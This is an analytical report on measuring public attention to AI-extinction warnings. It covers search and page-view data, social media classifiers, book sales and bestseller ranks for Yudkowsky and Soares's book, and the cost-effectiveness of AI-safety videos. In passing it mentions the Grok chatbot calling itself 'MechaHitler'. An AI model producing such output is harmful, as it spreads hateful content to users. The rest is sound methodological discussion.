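Older studies that used human readers give more detail. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, paid online workers to judge 30 years of *New York Times* paragraphs for relevance to AI. Coverage of AI was lowest in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, note that the same study found growing concern about losing control of AI, so this concern was increasing years before the campaigns since 2023.

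*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted articles in Sweden by whether their core argument was about a short-term risk, a long-term risk such as human extinction, or no risk. After ChatGPT's release, articles about short-term risks increased the most, and those about long-term risks rose more modestly. Most articles had no core argument about risk. A count of articles about "AI risk" can therefore grow quickly even if few of the added articles are about extinction.

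### Wikipedia page views

Wikipedia publishes daily view counts for each article. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) prefers these figures to Google Trends as a measure of attention to news events, because they are actual counts and anyone can retrieve the same numbers later. They leave out people who don't open a Wikipedia article, including those who get the same facts from a chatbot. Someone who hears about Yudkowsky and Soares's book might also look up the book, either author, or existential risk from AI, so a researcher who tracks only one of these pages will miss views of the others.

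Page views also offer a simple way to measure how long attention lasts. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* adds up an article's daily views over a year and divides the total by the number on the busiest day. It calls the result the *effective duration*:

effective duration = total views ÷ peak daily views.

An article's effective duration is its total views for the year divided by its views on the peak day, so an article with 400,000 views in the year and 50,000 on its peak day has an effective duration of eight days.

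Dividing a page's total views by its views on the busiest day gives a good estimate of how long attention lasted when the page is a new article about a sudden event, but it can mislead when the page already has regular readers. Suppose a page on AI extinction gets 1,000 views every day for a year, except for one day when a resignation in the news pushes it to 20,000. The total is 384,000, so the formula gives about 19 days, although the extra interest lasted only one day. Subtracting the usual 1,000 views from each day before dividing corrects the error. Any estimate of how quickly attention to a warning fades needs this correction, because some people look up the subject even when there is no warning in the news.

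### Posts and views on social media

The view count under a post on X doesn't show how many people saw it. According to X's *About view counts*, any logged-in user who views the post adds to the count, including its author. A person who sees it on a computer and again on a phone is counted twice, while views of a copy embedded in a news article aren't counted. The page gives no minimum viewing time and doesn't mention automated accounts. After Coxon's resignation, Fortune wrote of "over 100 million accounts on X", which a view count can't show, since 100 million views could come from 20 million people who each saw a post five times.

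View counts on X measure reach rather than attention, because the ranking system shows posts to people who never asked for them. Writing a post takes more effort, so the number of posts is a better sign that people noticed something. But most users of any platform rarely post. A thousand posts about extinction might also come from a thousand people or from 50 people who wrote 20 each, and the only way to tell is to count distinct authors.

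Changes in the total number of posts on a platform can also affect the share that are about AI. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) searched r/teenagers, a Reddit forum, for posts with AI-related keywords. From 2023 to 2025, these made up 9,317 of 2,159,123 posts, or 0.43%. From January to July 2026, they made up 3,007 of 278,468, or 1.08%. The share grew to about two and a half times its earlier level, but the average number of AI posts rose by only about two-thirds, from roughly 260 a month to 430. The share grew faster because the forum's total fell from about 60,000 posts a month to 40,000. AI did take up more of the conversation, but the change in share overstates the growth in the number of posts about it.

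Social-media counts can miss posts that users or moderators have removed. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) collected 849,603 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI products but had to leave out about 181,000 of them (21%) for this reason. If moderators delete repetitive posts during a big news story, the data will understate the spike in posts.

Access to data is another weakness. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ended the free access that many academic studies had depended on. Data can also be missing from platforms that still give researchers access. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), which compares how different media portray health uses of AI, has no TikTok data after August 2024 because of an unresolved fault in the platform's data service. These problems make it hard to use one platform to build a long series spanning the campaigns of 2025 and 2026.

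Researchers who can't collect every post have to choose which accounts to follow. *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)* started with about 50 hand-picked Twitter accounts and worked outwards through the accounts they followed. This is a sensible way to study what prominent people in AI say to one another, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a warning had reached anyone new, because the sample starts with people who already discuss AI.

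### Sorting posts by topic and opinion

After collecting posts, researchers need to identify those about AI risk. The simplest method is to search for keywords. *Topic models* find groups of words that tend to appear together, and a researcher then reads some examples and names each group. More recently, researchers have written a definition of the posts they want and asked a language model to apply it to every post. They check the results by labelling a sample themselves. *Precision* is the share of the selected posts that fit the definition, and *recall* is the share of all posts fitting the definition that the model selected.

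In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, dated January 2025 to June 2026, for descriptions of harm from AI. The model selected about 575,000 posts. The researchers checked 100 posts, half selected and half rejected, and reported a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97. This means that 35 of the 50 selected posts described harm from AI, as did one of the 50 rejected posts.

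Recall is much lower in the full collection, because the model rejected about nine times as many posts as it selected. If one in 50 of the roughly 5.1 million rejected posts was about harm, the model missed about 100,000 such posts and found about 400,000, so recall would be close to 80%. That estimate is very rough because it depends on a single mistake in the sample, but it shows why a test on equal numbers of selected and rejected posts can overstate a classifier's recall.

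Errors like these also affect trends. If *s* is the true share of posts about a subject, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of unrelated posts that the classifier selects by mistake, then

measured share = r × s + f × (1 − s).

The figures from Rowe and colleagues imply a recall close to 80% and a false-selection rate close to 3%. At exactly those rates, if the true share doubles from 1% to 2%, the measured share rises only from 3.8% to 4.5%, because most of the selected posts are mistakes at both dates. If the true share stays at 1% but the false-selection rate rises to 4%, perhaps because people start making jokes that the classifier wrongly selects, the measured share rises to 4.8%, more than it did when real interest doubled. A single accuracy figure for the whole study can't rule this out, so researchers should check a sample of posts from each period.

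Rowe and colleagues found that the number of posts about AI harms in the Reddit forums they studied grew throughout the 18 months from January 2025 to June 2026. Some of this growth may come from how they chose the forums, which were those with the highest share of posts about AI harms in the last two months. Forums chosen because they have many complaints at the end of a period will tend to have had fewer at the beginning, even if complaints across Reddit stayed level.

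The study did pick up reactions to sudden events within days. Posts mourning the loss of an AI companion jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew an older model, and again in February 2026, when it retired that model for good. Rowe and colleagues plotted the posts by week but did not estimate how quickly the spikes faded.

Their data cover the launch of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but show its effect poorly. The researchers counted posts about hypothetical harms only if the writer clearly expressed anxiety, dread or distress. They would have excluded a post by a reader who calmly explained why the book had convinced him. More than 70% of the posts were about harm to the writer personally, and the most common category by far was user frustration.

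Opinion is harder to classify than topic. *Why They Disagree* (2025) had two language models label 1,943 conclusions that speakers had drawn about AI risk as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. One speaker thought current risks came from unreliable systems and human misuse, not from overly capable AI. The models labelled this optimistic about extinction and pessimistic about reliability. A study that allowed only one label per statement would lose one of those judgments. A rise in its measure of "pessimism about AI" could come entirely from people who think extinction is a distraction.

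People also find this kind of sorting difficult. When two of Rowe's team independently judged whether the model had assigned 60 posts to the right categories, they agreed on about 72% of the posts. A category's name also may not match its contents. Shen matched news topics to a standard list of AI risks by similarity of wording, and the series labelled "misinformation" peaked mainly with news about AI laws and company safety commitments. The category for failures of AI systems themselves, including the most severe, had no series.

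Anthis and colleagues say there is still relatively little large-scale research on how people discuss AI. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and tweets from 2018 to 2024, interviewed 57 AI professionals, and found that whether to slow down or speed up AI was one of three main debates. They wanted to understand how people make sense of AI, and a list of debates can't show whether a particular book increased discussion of one of them.

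### What would make a count credible

Researchers should choose their search terms before they look at the data. Suppose someone tries 20 unrelated terms, each equally likely to reach its yearly peak in any week. The chance that at least one of them peaks in the four weeks after a book launch is 1 − (48/52)²⁰, or about 80%, so anyone who picks the best graph afterwards will usually find an apparent effect. For the 2025 book, a fair list might have included the title, "AI extinction" and "superintelligence", with a rule for combining them and a baseline from the year before.

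A spike that appears in searches, page views and the number of distinct people posting is unlikely to come from Google's added noise or a change in which outlets a database covers. The counts are not independent, though. The political scientists Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White showed in a randomised experiment that news stories cause people to post about a subject, so one widely reprinted article could raise every count at once.

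A comparison topic helps to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. If searches about extinction rise by 60% after a book's launch while searches about AI and jobs rise by 50%, extinction has gained only about 7% relative to jobs (1.6 ÷ 1.5). That 7% would understate the book's effect if readers alarmed by it also searched for AI and jobs. The book is less likely to raise searches about a topic outside AI, such as nuclear war, but a comparison with that topic wouldn't correct for a new chatbot that made people curious about AI in the same week.

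## What book sales and bestseller lists show

Buying a $30 hardcover takes more commitment than searching for its title on Google, so sales should be better evidence that people care about a subject. MIRI reported that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number 7 on the New York Times nonfiction list, but didn't say how many copies it had sold. A rank shows only how a book sold compared with other books in a single week, and an author's supporters can time many of their purchases for that week.

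### Counting and ranking

Most American book sales figures come from Circana BookScan, which tracks printed books. Publishers Weekly (2025), whose charts use BookScan data, lists the sources as independent and chain bookstores, wholesalers and distributors. BookScan doesn't count e-books, audiobooks or most sales to libraries, which can make up a large share of a book's sales. *AEP five months later* (lethain, 2019) gives the author's own sales figures for a book on managing software engineers. In the first few months, about 60% of the copies sold were hardcovers, 30% were Kindle e-books and 10% were audiobooks, so a count of printed copies would have missed about 40% of sales.

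Publishers' own totals are usually broader than BookScan's. Simon & Schuster announced that a book about Donald Trump had sold more than 300,000 copies in its opening week, but that total included preorders, e-books, audiobooks and unfilled orders (Barrow, 2026, *New Trump book, 'Regime Change,' has sold 300,000 copies*). Comparing it with another book's BookScan count would be unfair.

Even accurate BookScan figures are easy to misread. Willison's *No, Most Books Don't Sell Only a Dozen Copies* quotes the writer Lincoln Michel on a widely repeated claim that most published books sell only 99 copies. The figure covered one year's sales of every book in BookScan's system, which would include books long past their best sales years.

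The New York Times collects confidential sales reports from booksellers it selects and publishes ranks without sales figures. Its editors decide whether to count bulk orders, and they can mark a book with a dagger when shops report such orders. The list can therefore differ from BookScan's sales counts. In the week ending 27 September 2025, a book by the comedian John Fugelsang sold 4,920 hardcovers, according to Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025). It was missing from the Times hardcover list for that week, as reproduced in LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025). Books by Steven Pinker and Jill Lepore were on the list, although BookScan counted fewer than 3,700 sales of each. The Times doesn't publish its weighting, so outsiders can't tell why the list differed from BookScan.

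### The first two weeks

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale on a Tuesday, so its first sales week had only five days. The LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* reported that the book ranked 7th on the Times list for combined print and e-books and 8th on the hardcover list. But it ranked 13th on the Publishers Weekly hardcover list for the same week, as reprinted in WTOP's *US-Best-Sellers-Books-PW*.

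The book ranked 8th on the Times list and 13th at Publishers Weekly because the two lists include different books. Six of the books above it at Publishers Weekly were about cookery, diet, self-help or religion, and none of these is in the Times top eight, as preserved in The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025). Without them, the book would rank seventh. The Times list also includes Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, which was too old for the Publishers Weekly chart, and this moves the book back to eighth.

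Publishers Weekly's second-week figures also set an upper limit on the book's first-week sales. They give each book's sales for the week and for the year so far, so subtracting the weekly figure from the yearly one shows how many copies a new book had sold by the end of its first week. The table shows the results for four books that came out at about the same time.

| Book | Rank in first week | First week | Second week | Change |
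|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Poems & Prayers* | 2 | 37,030 | 32,348 | −13% |
| *Good Things* | 3 | 22,435 | 11,775 | −48% |
| *The Biblio Diet* | 4 | 22,188 | 4,332 | −80% |
| *History Matters* | 9 | 9,217 | 5,988 | −35% |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 13 | under 9,217 | under 3,694 | unknown |

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ranked below *History Matters* in its first week, so it sold fewer than 9,217 hardcovers through the US shops BookScan tracks. In the second week it was outside the top 25, where the last book sold 3,694, so its two-week total in those shops was under 13,000 hardcovers. If hardcovers were 60% of its sales, as they were for lethain's book, it sold fewer than about 15,000 copies in all formats in the first week. The real share could easily be different, and none of these figures includes sales abroad. The book reached number 8 in Apple Books' nonfiction chart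 and number 2 in the British one, as thezvi noted in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book entered the New York Times hardcover list dated 5 October 2025 and had dropped off by 12 October. This was common, as five of the eight new entries on the 5 October list were gone a week later, when Kamala Harris's memoir and several other new books came in. Haidt's book, a warning about what smartphones do to children, was in its 78th week on the list when Yudkowsky and Soares's was in its first. A run that long needs a steady supply of new buyers, which no launch campaign could provide by itself.

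### The preorder drive

MIRI began asking for preorders in May 2025, four months before publication. Bensinger explained in *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book* that preorders count as first-week sales and so help decide a book's place on the bestseller lists. He thought 10,000 preorders would probably be enough to reach the list and 20,000 almost certainly would. At 50,000, Yudkowsky and Soares would be "blowing the publishing industry's mind". BookScan's figures suggest that preorders fell far short of 50,000, unless most were for e-books, audiobooks or copies abroad.

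He asked supporters to "shock the world with preorders" and wrote that few authors had a community like the one MIRI had built over twenty years. MIRI also offered two online events only to people who had preordered: a conversation between Soares and the blogger Tim Urban, and a question session with both authors. In launch week, MIRI suggested buying a few extra copies as Christmas presents.

This was all legitimate, and other authors do the same. In *The Nerd Reich is a New York Times Instant Bestseller*, Duran (2026) thanked readers who had preordered his first book or bought it in its opening week, when it entered the hardcover list at number 3. In *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (peterbarnett, 2025), a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity warned that the lists can penalise bulk orders of more than about 50 copies, and tried to avoid inflating the figures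 by asking people to buy only copies that someone would read. Bulk orders can also have innocent purposes. University groups ordered copies of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) early for their reading groups, partly so that the publisher would print enough.

A preorder drive makes a book's first-week rank a poor guide to wider demand. Suppose two books each sell 10,000 copies in 20 weeks. The first has supporters who order months ahead, so it sells 6,000 copies in its first week and 4,000 over the next 19. The second sells 500 every week. Only the first becomes a bestseller, although the second sells more than twice as many copies a week after that. On the Times list of 12 October, three books with BookScan sales of around 4,000 hardcovers each ranked 11th, 13th and 14th. A few thousand organised supporters buying one copy each could therefore put a book on the list in an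 ordinary week.

Preorders are also weak evidence of how persuasive a book is, because hardly anyone who preorders it has read it. They mostly measure how many people already care about the authors or the cause. Some of the appeals to preorder appeared on forums where readers had been discussing AI risk for years. One reader asked peterbarnett whether the book had anything new for someone who had already read nearly everything MIRI had published. He replied that it was written much more for newcomers. So the people MIRI could most easily ask to preorder were often those who least needed convincing.

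In one exception, a supporter commenting under the same post said he had used his preorder as an opening to talk to his parents about AI risk. They were more receptive than he expected and ordered the book too.

### Why a rank might still matter

MIRI could accept all this and still say the rank was useful, because an interviewer or bookseller who sees "bestseller" may never ask who bought the copies. Soares passed on the publisher's advice that preorders would help by affecting the list. One LessWrong commenter said that, as they understood it, bookshops give the list a fair amount of weight when deciding what to stock. The publisher still opens its page for Yudkowsky and Soares with "Instant New York Times Bestseller".

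Some evidence suggests that appearing on the Times list increases a book's sales. The economist Alan Sorensen compared hardcover novels on the list with novels that had sold enough to qualify but were mistakenly left off. Being listed raised sales modestly for the average book and much more for books by new authors. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was its authors' first book for a mass market, so it may have gained more than most, although Sorensen's results are for fiction and from an earlier period.

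The bestseller rank can't explain publicity that came before it. The Guardian made the book its book of the day on 22 September 2025, two days after the first sales week ended, and thezvi noted that the Times list lags sales by about two weeks. Many of the launch reviews and interviews must have come from the publisher's efforts, the endorsements and the alarming title. Preorders could have helped in other ways before publication, since a publisher that expects a book to succeed has good reason to promote it harder. Bensinger expected preorders placed by mid-July to affect the size of the first print run, and *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reported that the strength of preorders surprised some of the publisher's staff.

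To show that the rank itself brought attention, MIRI would need examples of invitations, reviews or bookshop orders that came after the list and mentioned it. Even these might have come without the rank, since the book had so many well-known endorsers.

### From copies sold to minds changed

The number of people a book persuades through reading is roughly

copies sold × readers per copy × share who read enough to follow the argument × share of those not already convinced × share of those who change their minds.

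Suppose a book sells 100,000 copies and each copy has at most one reader. If half of the buyers read enough to be persuaded, 40% of those were not already convinced, and a quarter of that group change their minds, the book has persuaded 5,000 people. The United States has more than 260 million adults. Even if all 100,000 buyers changed their minds, the share of adults who were worried would rise by less than 0.04 percentage points. That is far too little for any poll to detect, so if the book did move national opinion, it did so mainly by changing the minds of people who never read it.

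None of the quantities in the formula is easy to measure. Readers per copy can be well above one for a library book and zero for an unwanted gift. Many people never finish the serious books they buy. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made a light-hearted estimate of how far people read, using the five passages that Kindle readers highlighted most in each book. He averaged their page numbers and divided by the length of the book. Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* scored 2.4%, which suggests that few readers got far beyond the introduction. The method would underrate a book that puts its best lines at the start, and it misses readers who don't highlight. Audiobook services could measure completion directly, but they rarely publish the results.

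We can't tell from ratings how many readers changed their minds. Soon after the launch, thezvi reported that Yudkowsky and Soares's book averaged 4.8 out of 5 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads. On Apple Books it averages 4.7, from only 78 ratings. People who expect to hate a book seldom buy it, and supporters have a reason to leave five stars. Readers can also admire a book without agreeing with it. The physicist Michael Nielsen, for example, gave this one five stars on Goodreads although he saw significant holes in its central argument.

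Most people who encounter Yudkowsky and Soares's argument will do so second-hand. The policy researcher David Karsten, quoted by thezvi, pointed out that most conversations about any book are with people who haven't read it. Their impression depends partly on which review they saw. Stephen Marche, writing in the New York Times, compared the book to a Scientology manual. David Shariatmadari of the Guardian called it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought anyone who cared about the future should read it. Sales figures would reflect only how these reviews affected purchases, though Marche's may well have made its readers less worried. Yudkowsky and Soares's podcast interviews reached far more people than the book could have, and those listeners heard the argument directly from them.

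### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

A book's sales rank may have little to do with its influence. An earlier example is *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Oxford University Press published in July 2014. It is a dense academic study of how a machine much more intelligent than humans might escape control. The book sold better than expected, and early shortages delayed deliveries. Its best-known rank is 17th on the Times list of science books for August 2014, a much less prominent position than Yudkowsky and Soares reached.

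But its readers included some of the most powerful people in technology. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that August and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates also recommended it. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. That December, Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI.

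People often credit Bostrom with making concern about AI risk respectable among such readers. Their dated statements are better evidence of influence than a bestseller ranking, because they name the book and show that these people took it seriously. They don't show what the same people would have thought without it. In June 2014, before the book was published, Musk told CNBC that he had invested in an AI company to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology. Stephen Hawking and three other scientists had published a similar warning in the Independent that May. Bostrom may have given people who were already uneasy a fuller argument and a respectable source to cite.

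A book can also influence people in ways its admirers don't want. If *Superintelligence* helped persuade OpenAI's founders, part of its legacy is a company that set out to build very advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not consider a similar result a success for their own book.

### Better evidence

Sales totals for books like these are hard to find. In *Copies sold of What We Owe the Future*, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum had to ask other users how many copies MacAskill's book had sold, or how to estimate it. Publishers and BookScan subscribers can see weekly figures, and we would learn much more from a chart of the six months after a book's launch than from its first-week rank.

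A decline in sales over those months would be normal. Lethain's book sold 7,112 copies between its release on 20 May 2019 and the end of June, about 1,200 a week, then about 380 a week in the next quarter and 230 a week in the first three weeks of October. So it is more useful to compare *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with other serious nonfiction that had similar first-week sales. If its sales fell more slowly than theirs, people outside MIRI's community were probably buying it.

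Later rises in sales would also need careful interpretation. A jump in September 2026 might mean that Jacob Coxon's resignation led people to buy Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which case sales would be as much an effect of public concern as a cause. Vintage had also scheduled the British paperback for 17 September, so higher sales in Britain could simply reflect the lower price.

A survey could separate converts from existing supporters by asking buyers how worried they are about AI when they order the book, then asking again a few months later, along with how much of it they have read. If buyers have to recall their earlier views, many will misremember them. People who preordered had to request access to MIRI's online events, so MIRI could have used a short questionnaire at that point to find out how many were new to the subject. The questionnaire would have missed buyers who weren't interested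 in the events, probably including many of the newcomers.

Library holds, the queues of people waiting to borrow a copy, are useful because they include curious readers who are unwilling to pay $30. A large number of people waiting for each copy the library owned, months after the launch, would be a good sign of wider interest. But supporters can organise these requests too. Duran thanked readers who had asked for his book at their local library in the same sentence as those who had preordered it.

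## How the reach of podcasts and videos is measured

Many more people have watched videos about AI risk than have bought books about it, and video platforms keep more detailed records than publishers. YouTube shows channel owners the total time people have spent watching each video, which is a better sign of attention than the number of views. Since March 2025, YouTube has counted a view of a Short (a brief vertical clip) whenever it starts to play, even if the viewer swipes it away a second later.

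Researchers usually measure watch time in viewer-minutes. A viewer-minute is one minute of a video watched by one person, so ten people who watch for six minutes each produce as many viewer-minutes as sixty people who watch for one minute.

### Putting a price on attention

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen ranked YouTube channels about AI safety by value for money. They wanted to do for AI safety what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, used the formula

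quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Q_a × Q_f × Q_m,

and divided the result by the cost in dollars. The first three terms give plain viewer-minutes. Some creators sent in their own viewing data. For the others, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video. The last three terms are judgements.

| Factor | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
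| Q_a, quality of audience | How much it matters to reach these viewers, compared with people picked at random from the whole world | 1 for a random person; normally 0.1 to 100 and mostly 1 to 10 |
| Q_f, fidelity of message | How well the video conveys something important, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, a YouTuber who has covered AI safety for about ten years | 1 for Miles; normally 0.01 to 10 |
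| Q_m, alignment of message | How close the message is to the one the scorer most wants to spread | −1 to 1 |

A video has a fidelity of 1/4 if you would trade four minutes of it for one minute of a Miles video. Someone who mainly wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety, and thinks a call to pause AI is half as valuable, would give a video calling for a pause an alignment of 0.5. A video demanding faster AI development might get −1. Abramovitch would rate audience quality as high as a billion if the only viewer were the US president.

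The cost figures include unpaid work at its market value and subtract income from advertisements and sponsors. On this basis, good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. A 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl cost about $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, which comes to 60 million viewer-minutes, or about 8 per dollar. Paying people the average world wage to watch would buy about 10 viewer-minutes per dollar.

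The Super Bowl figure of 8 isn't adjusted for quality, so it isn't comparable with the good channels' 150 to 300. Abramovitch and Chen suggest tripling it to 24 because Americans are richer and more influential than the average person. The good channels' figures are then 6 to 13 times the Super Bowl's, instead of 19 to 38 times. The adjusted figure still excludes the cost of making the advertisement and isn't reduced for how little anyone can explain in 30 seconds.

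### The 80,000 Hours videos

The best-documented videos are the first two from AI in Context, a YouTube channel that 80,000 Hours started in 2025. The first retells *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which companies build superintelligence within a few years. The second is about Grok, the chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Chana Messinger published their costs and audience figures in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025).

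| | *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* | *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one* |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Reported cost per watch hour | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The first video cost $160,000 and was watched for 1.4 million hours, which works out to $0.11 an hour, or 525 plain viewer-minutes per dollar. The same calculation for the second gives $0.42 an hour rather than $0.39, perhaps because the published costs are approximate. The average view of each video lasted a little over nine minutes.

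The second video cost only slightly more to make, but each hour of viewing cost about three and a half times as much. Producers spend almost all the money before release, so the cost per hour depends mainly on how many people watch, which is very hard to predict. 80,000 Hours had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for its first video. With 50,000 views of the same average length, an hour would have cost about $20.

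The videos relied on YouTube's recommendations for much of their audience. Only 4% of the first video's traffic and 1.1% of the second's came from outside YouTube. Thumbnails also matter, and 80,000 Hours tries dozens for each video, mostly after launch.

A list of successful channels also makes video look like a safer investment than it is. Trazzi, a podcaster and film-maker, spent 27 weeks and about $157,000 on a documentary about SB 1047, and it drew fewer viewers than he had hoped. 80,000 Hours spent nearly the same amount on its first video. An estimate of what the next $160,000 will buy should also include projects like Trazzi's and channels that closed before anyone ranked them.

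In early 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that the first video had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million. If average viewing time stayed the same, the cost per hour watched fell by about a tenth for both.

#### What an hour of watching is worth

Messinger thought a watch hour was worth somewhere between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely than readers to belong to the organisation's target audience and are probably less attentive, but they are also less likely to have found 80,000 Hours some other way.

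On that range, the first video cost between $0.33 and $33 for the equivalent of one reading hour, and the second between $1.17 and $117. A reader commenting on an update from 80,000 Hours (2025) calculated that the whole organisation spent $18 per hour of engagement in 2024. The first video's cost was between about one-fiftieth of that average and nearly twice as much. The $18 includes services such as career advice, so it is probably too high for an hour of reading alone. Messinger considered the video's cost reasonable even at 1/300.

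The choice of ratio also affects the organisation's totals. 80,000 Hours reported that its engagement hours in 2025 were already more than double those of 2024, mostly because of video. The first video alone produced 1.4 million hours, about 2.4 times the 2024 total of 579,000 used in the reader's calculation. At a ratio of 1/3, the video's hours count as 467,000, which is still a large addition, but at 1/300 they count as fewer than 5,000.

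### Disputes over the ranking

Michaël Trazzi also posts podcast clips on TikTok. Abramovitch and Chen credited these clips with 18 viewer-minutes per dollar, and Trazzi replied that the correct figure was 389. He described both numbers as quality-adjusted, but the 18 is treated as plain viewer-minutes in the later exchange, so most of the gap came from the data. Abramovitch had estimated the viewing time from the number of views, and his estimate was too low by a factor of about ten. He had also put the cost at $24,000, while Trazzi counted $8,000 for his four weeks of grant-funded work.

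Abramovitch defended his treatment of costs by arguing that Trazzi's should, if anything, be $26,000, since Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks and had asked funders for $2,000 a week. Abramovitch had counted everyone's unpaid time because creators could otherwise raise their scores by not paying themselves for a while. Trazzi accepted the $26,000 and supplied a total of 4.15 million viewer-minutes, or about 160 viewer-minutes per dollar.

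They also disagreed about quality. Abramovitch's three factors multiplied to 0.1 for the TikTok clips. Trazzi first estimated 2.0, then halved it to 1.0 after another commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take in much. The table applies both men's weights to each version of the data.

| Data | Plain viewer-minutes per dollar | With Abramovitch's weight of 0.1 | With Trazzi's weight of 1.0 |
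|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch and Chen's estimate, $24,000 | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| Trazzi's first correction, $8,000 | 389 | 39 | 389 |
| 4.15 million minutes, $26,000 | 160 | 16 | 160 |

Even with the best data, shown in the bottom row, the clips are either worse value than a Super Bowl advertisement or about as good value as the better YouTube channels.

Abramovitch replied that he had published the spreadsheet so that people could put in their own weights. He thought clips of other people's podcasts conveyed the message poorly and short videos drew a much less valuable audience. He also said that creators generally wanted him to use whatever analysis improved their own numbers. Trazzi complained that Abramovitch had asked for his data on the planned day of publication. Chen answered that he and Abramovitch had little time for the project and preferred to publish early and correct mistakes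 in public.

Like Trazzi, Robert Miles had corrections to the ranking. Miles, whose videos set the standard for fidelity, calculated that it understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. He had received about $300,000 in funding, not $1 million, and most of his viewing time was on Computerphile, another channel he appears on. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid years.

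Miles's high score for audience quality came partly from an informal poll. Abramovitch asked roughly 50 people, most of them at a San Francisco workspace and a regular social event, to name AI safety YouTubers. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. Trazzi pointed out that Miles had been almost the only person making such videos for years. Abramovitch conceded that his sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety, but thought the technically minded students who watch Miles were the right people to reach.

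That is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to recruit researchers, but a poor way to judge a campaign's effect on public opinion. A national poll gives an MIT student and a retired bus driver the same weight, so an evaluator interested in polls should set Q_a to about the same value for every adult in the country.

The alignment factor, Q_m, can be negative, in which case every extra viewer lowers the score. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* accuses a 2026 documentary of making the most extreme "doomers" look reasonable. A critic who holds that view would give the film a negative Q_m.

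### Whether every minute counts the same

Viewer-minutes count the hundredth minute someone watches the same as the first. One reader of Abramovitch and Chen's post would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long video, although the long video scores higher, with 240 million viewer-minutes to 200 million. Another reader ranked the channels by views per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, followed by AI in Context with 36.

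The same reader suggested taking the logarithm of each person's viewing time, so that each additional minute adds less than the one before. If *m* minutes score ln(1 + *m*), one person watching for an hour scores 4.1, while sixty people watching for one minute each score 41.6 in total, although both cases add up to 60 viewer-minutes. YouTube's totals don't show how long each person watched, so nobody can calculate this score from them exactly.

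Abramovitch asked his critics when they had last taken action because of a one-minute video. He thought value rose only slightly more slowly than viewing time. Another commenter doubted that anyone acts after watching any single video, but thought short clips were useful because they lead TikTok or YouTube to show the viewer more on the same subject.

Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, thought advertising prices could show how to weigh views of short clips against views of long videos. Advertisers pay roughly a tenth to a hundredth as much for a view of a short clip as for a view of a long video. But if people watch the video for nine minutes and the clip for 30 seconds, they spend 18 times longer on the video. A minute of the clip could then be worth anything from nearly twice as much as a minute of the video to about a sixth as much. These prices also reflect how likely viewers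 are to buy something, which may have little to do with whether they come to believe that AI is dangerous.

### From watching to acting

Several commenters objected that watch time measures exposure rather than effect. One compared it to counting bed nets handed out instead of malaria cases prevented. Another, who makes interactive training videos and so had an interest in the answer, pointed out that YouTube has no data on whether viewers understood what they watched. He thought Abramovitch and Chen had only measured cost per view. Abramovitch agreed that the outcomes worth paying for were thought, career changes, protests and letters to governments, and called viewer-minutes an imperfect proxy for engagement.

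Counting actions can produce a very different ranking. According to Trazzi, a video by the small channel Siliconversations led to about 2,000 emails to elected representatives from 80,000 views, or one email for every 40 views. The whole video was about sending these emails. A video for the same campaign group by Rational Animations, a much bigger channel, had many more views but led to fewer emails. An email count can include several emails from one enthusiast to different representatives, and it misses viewers who change career two years later.

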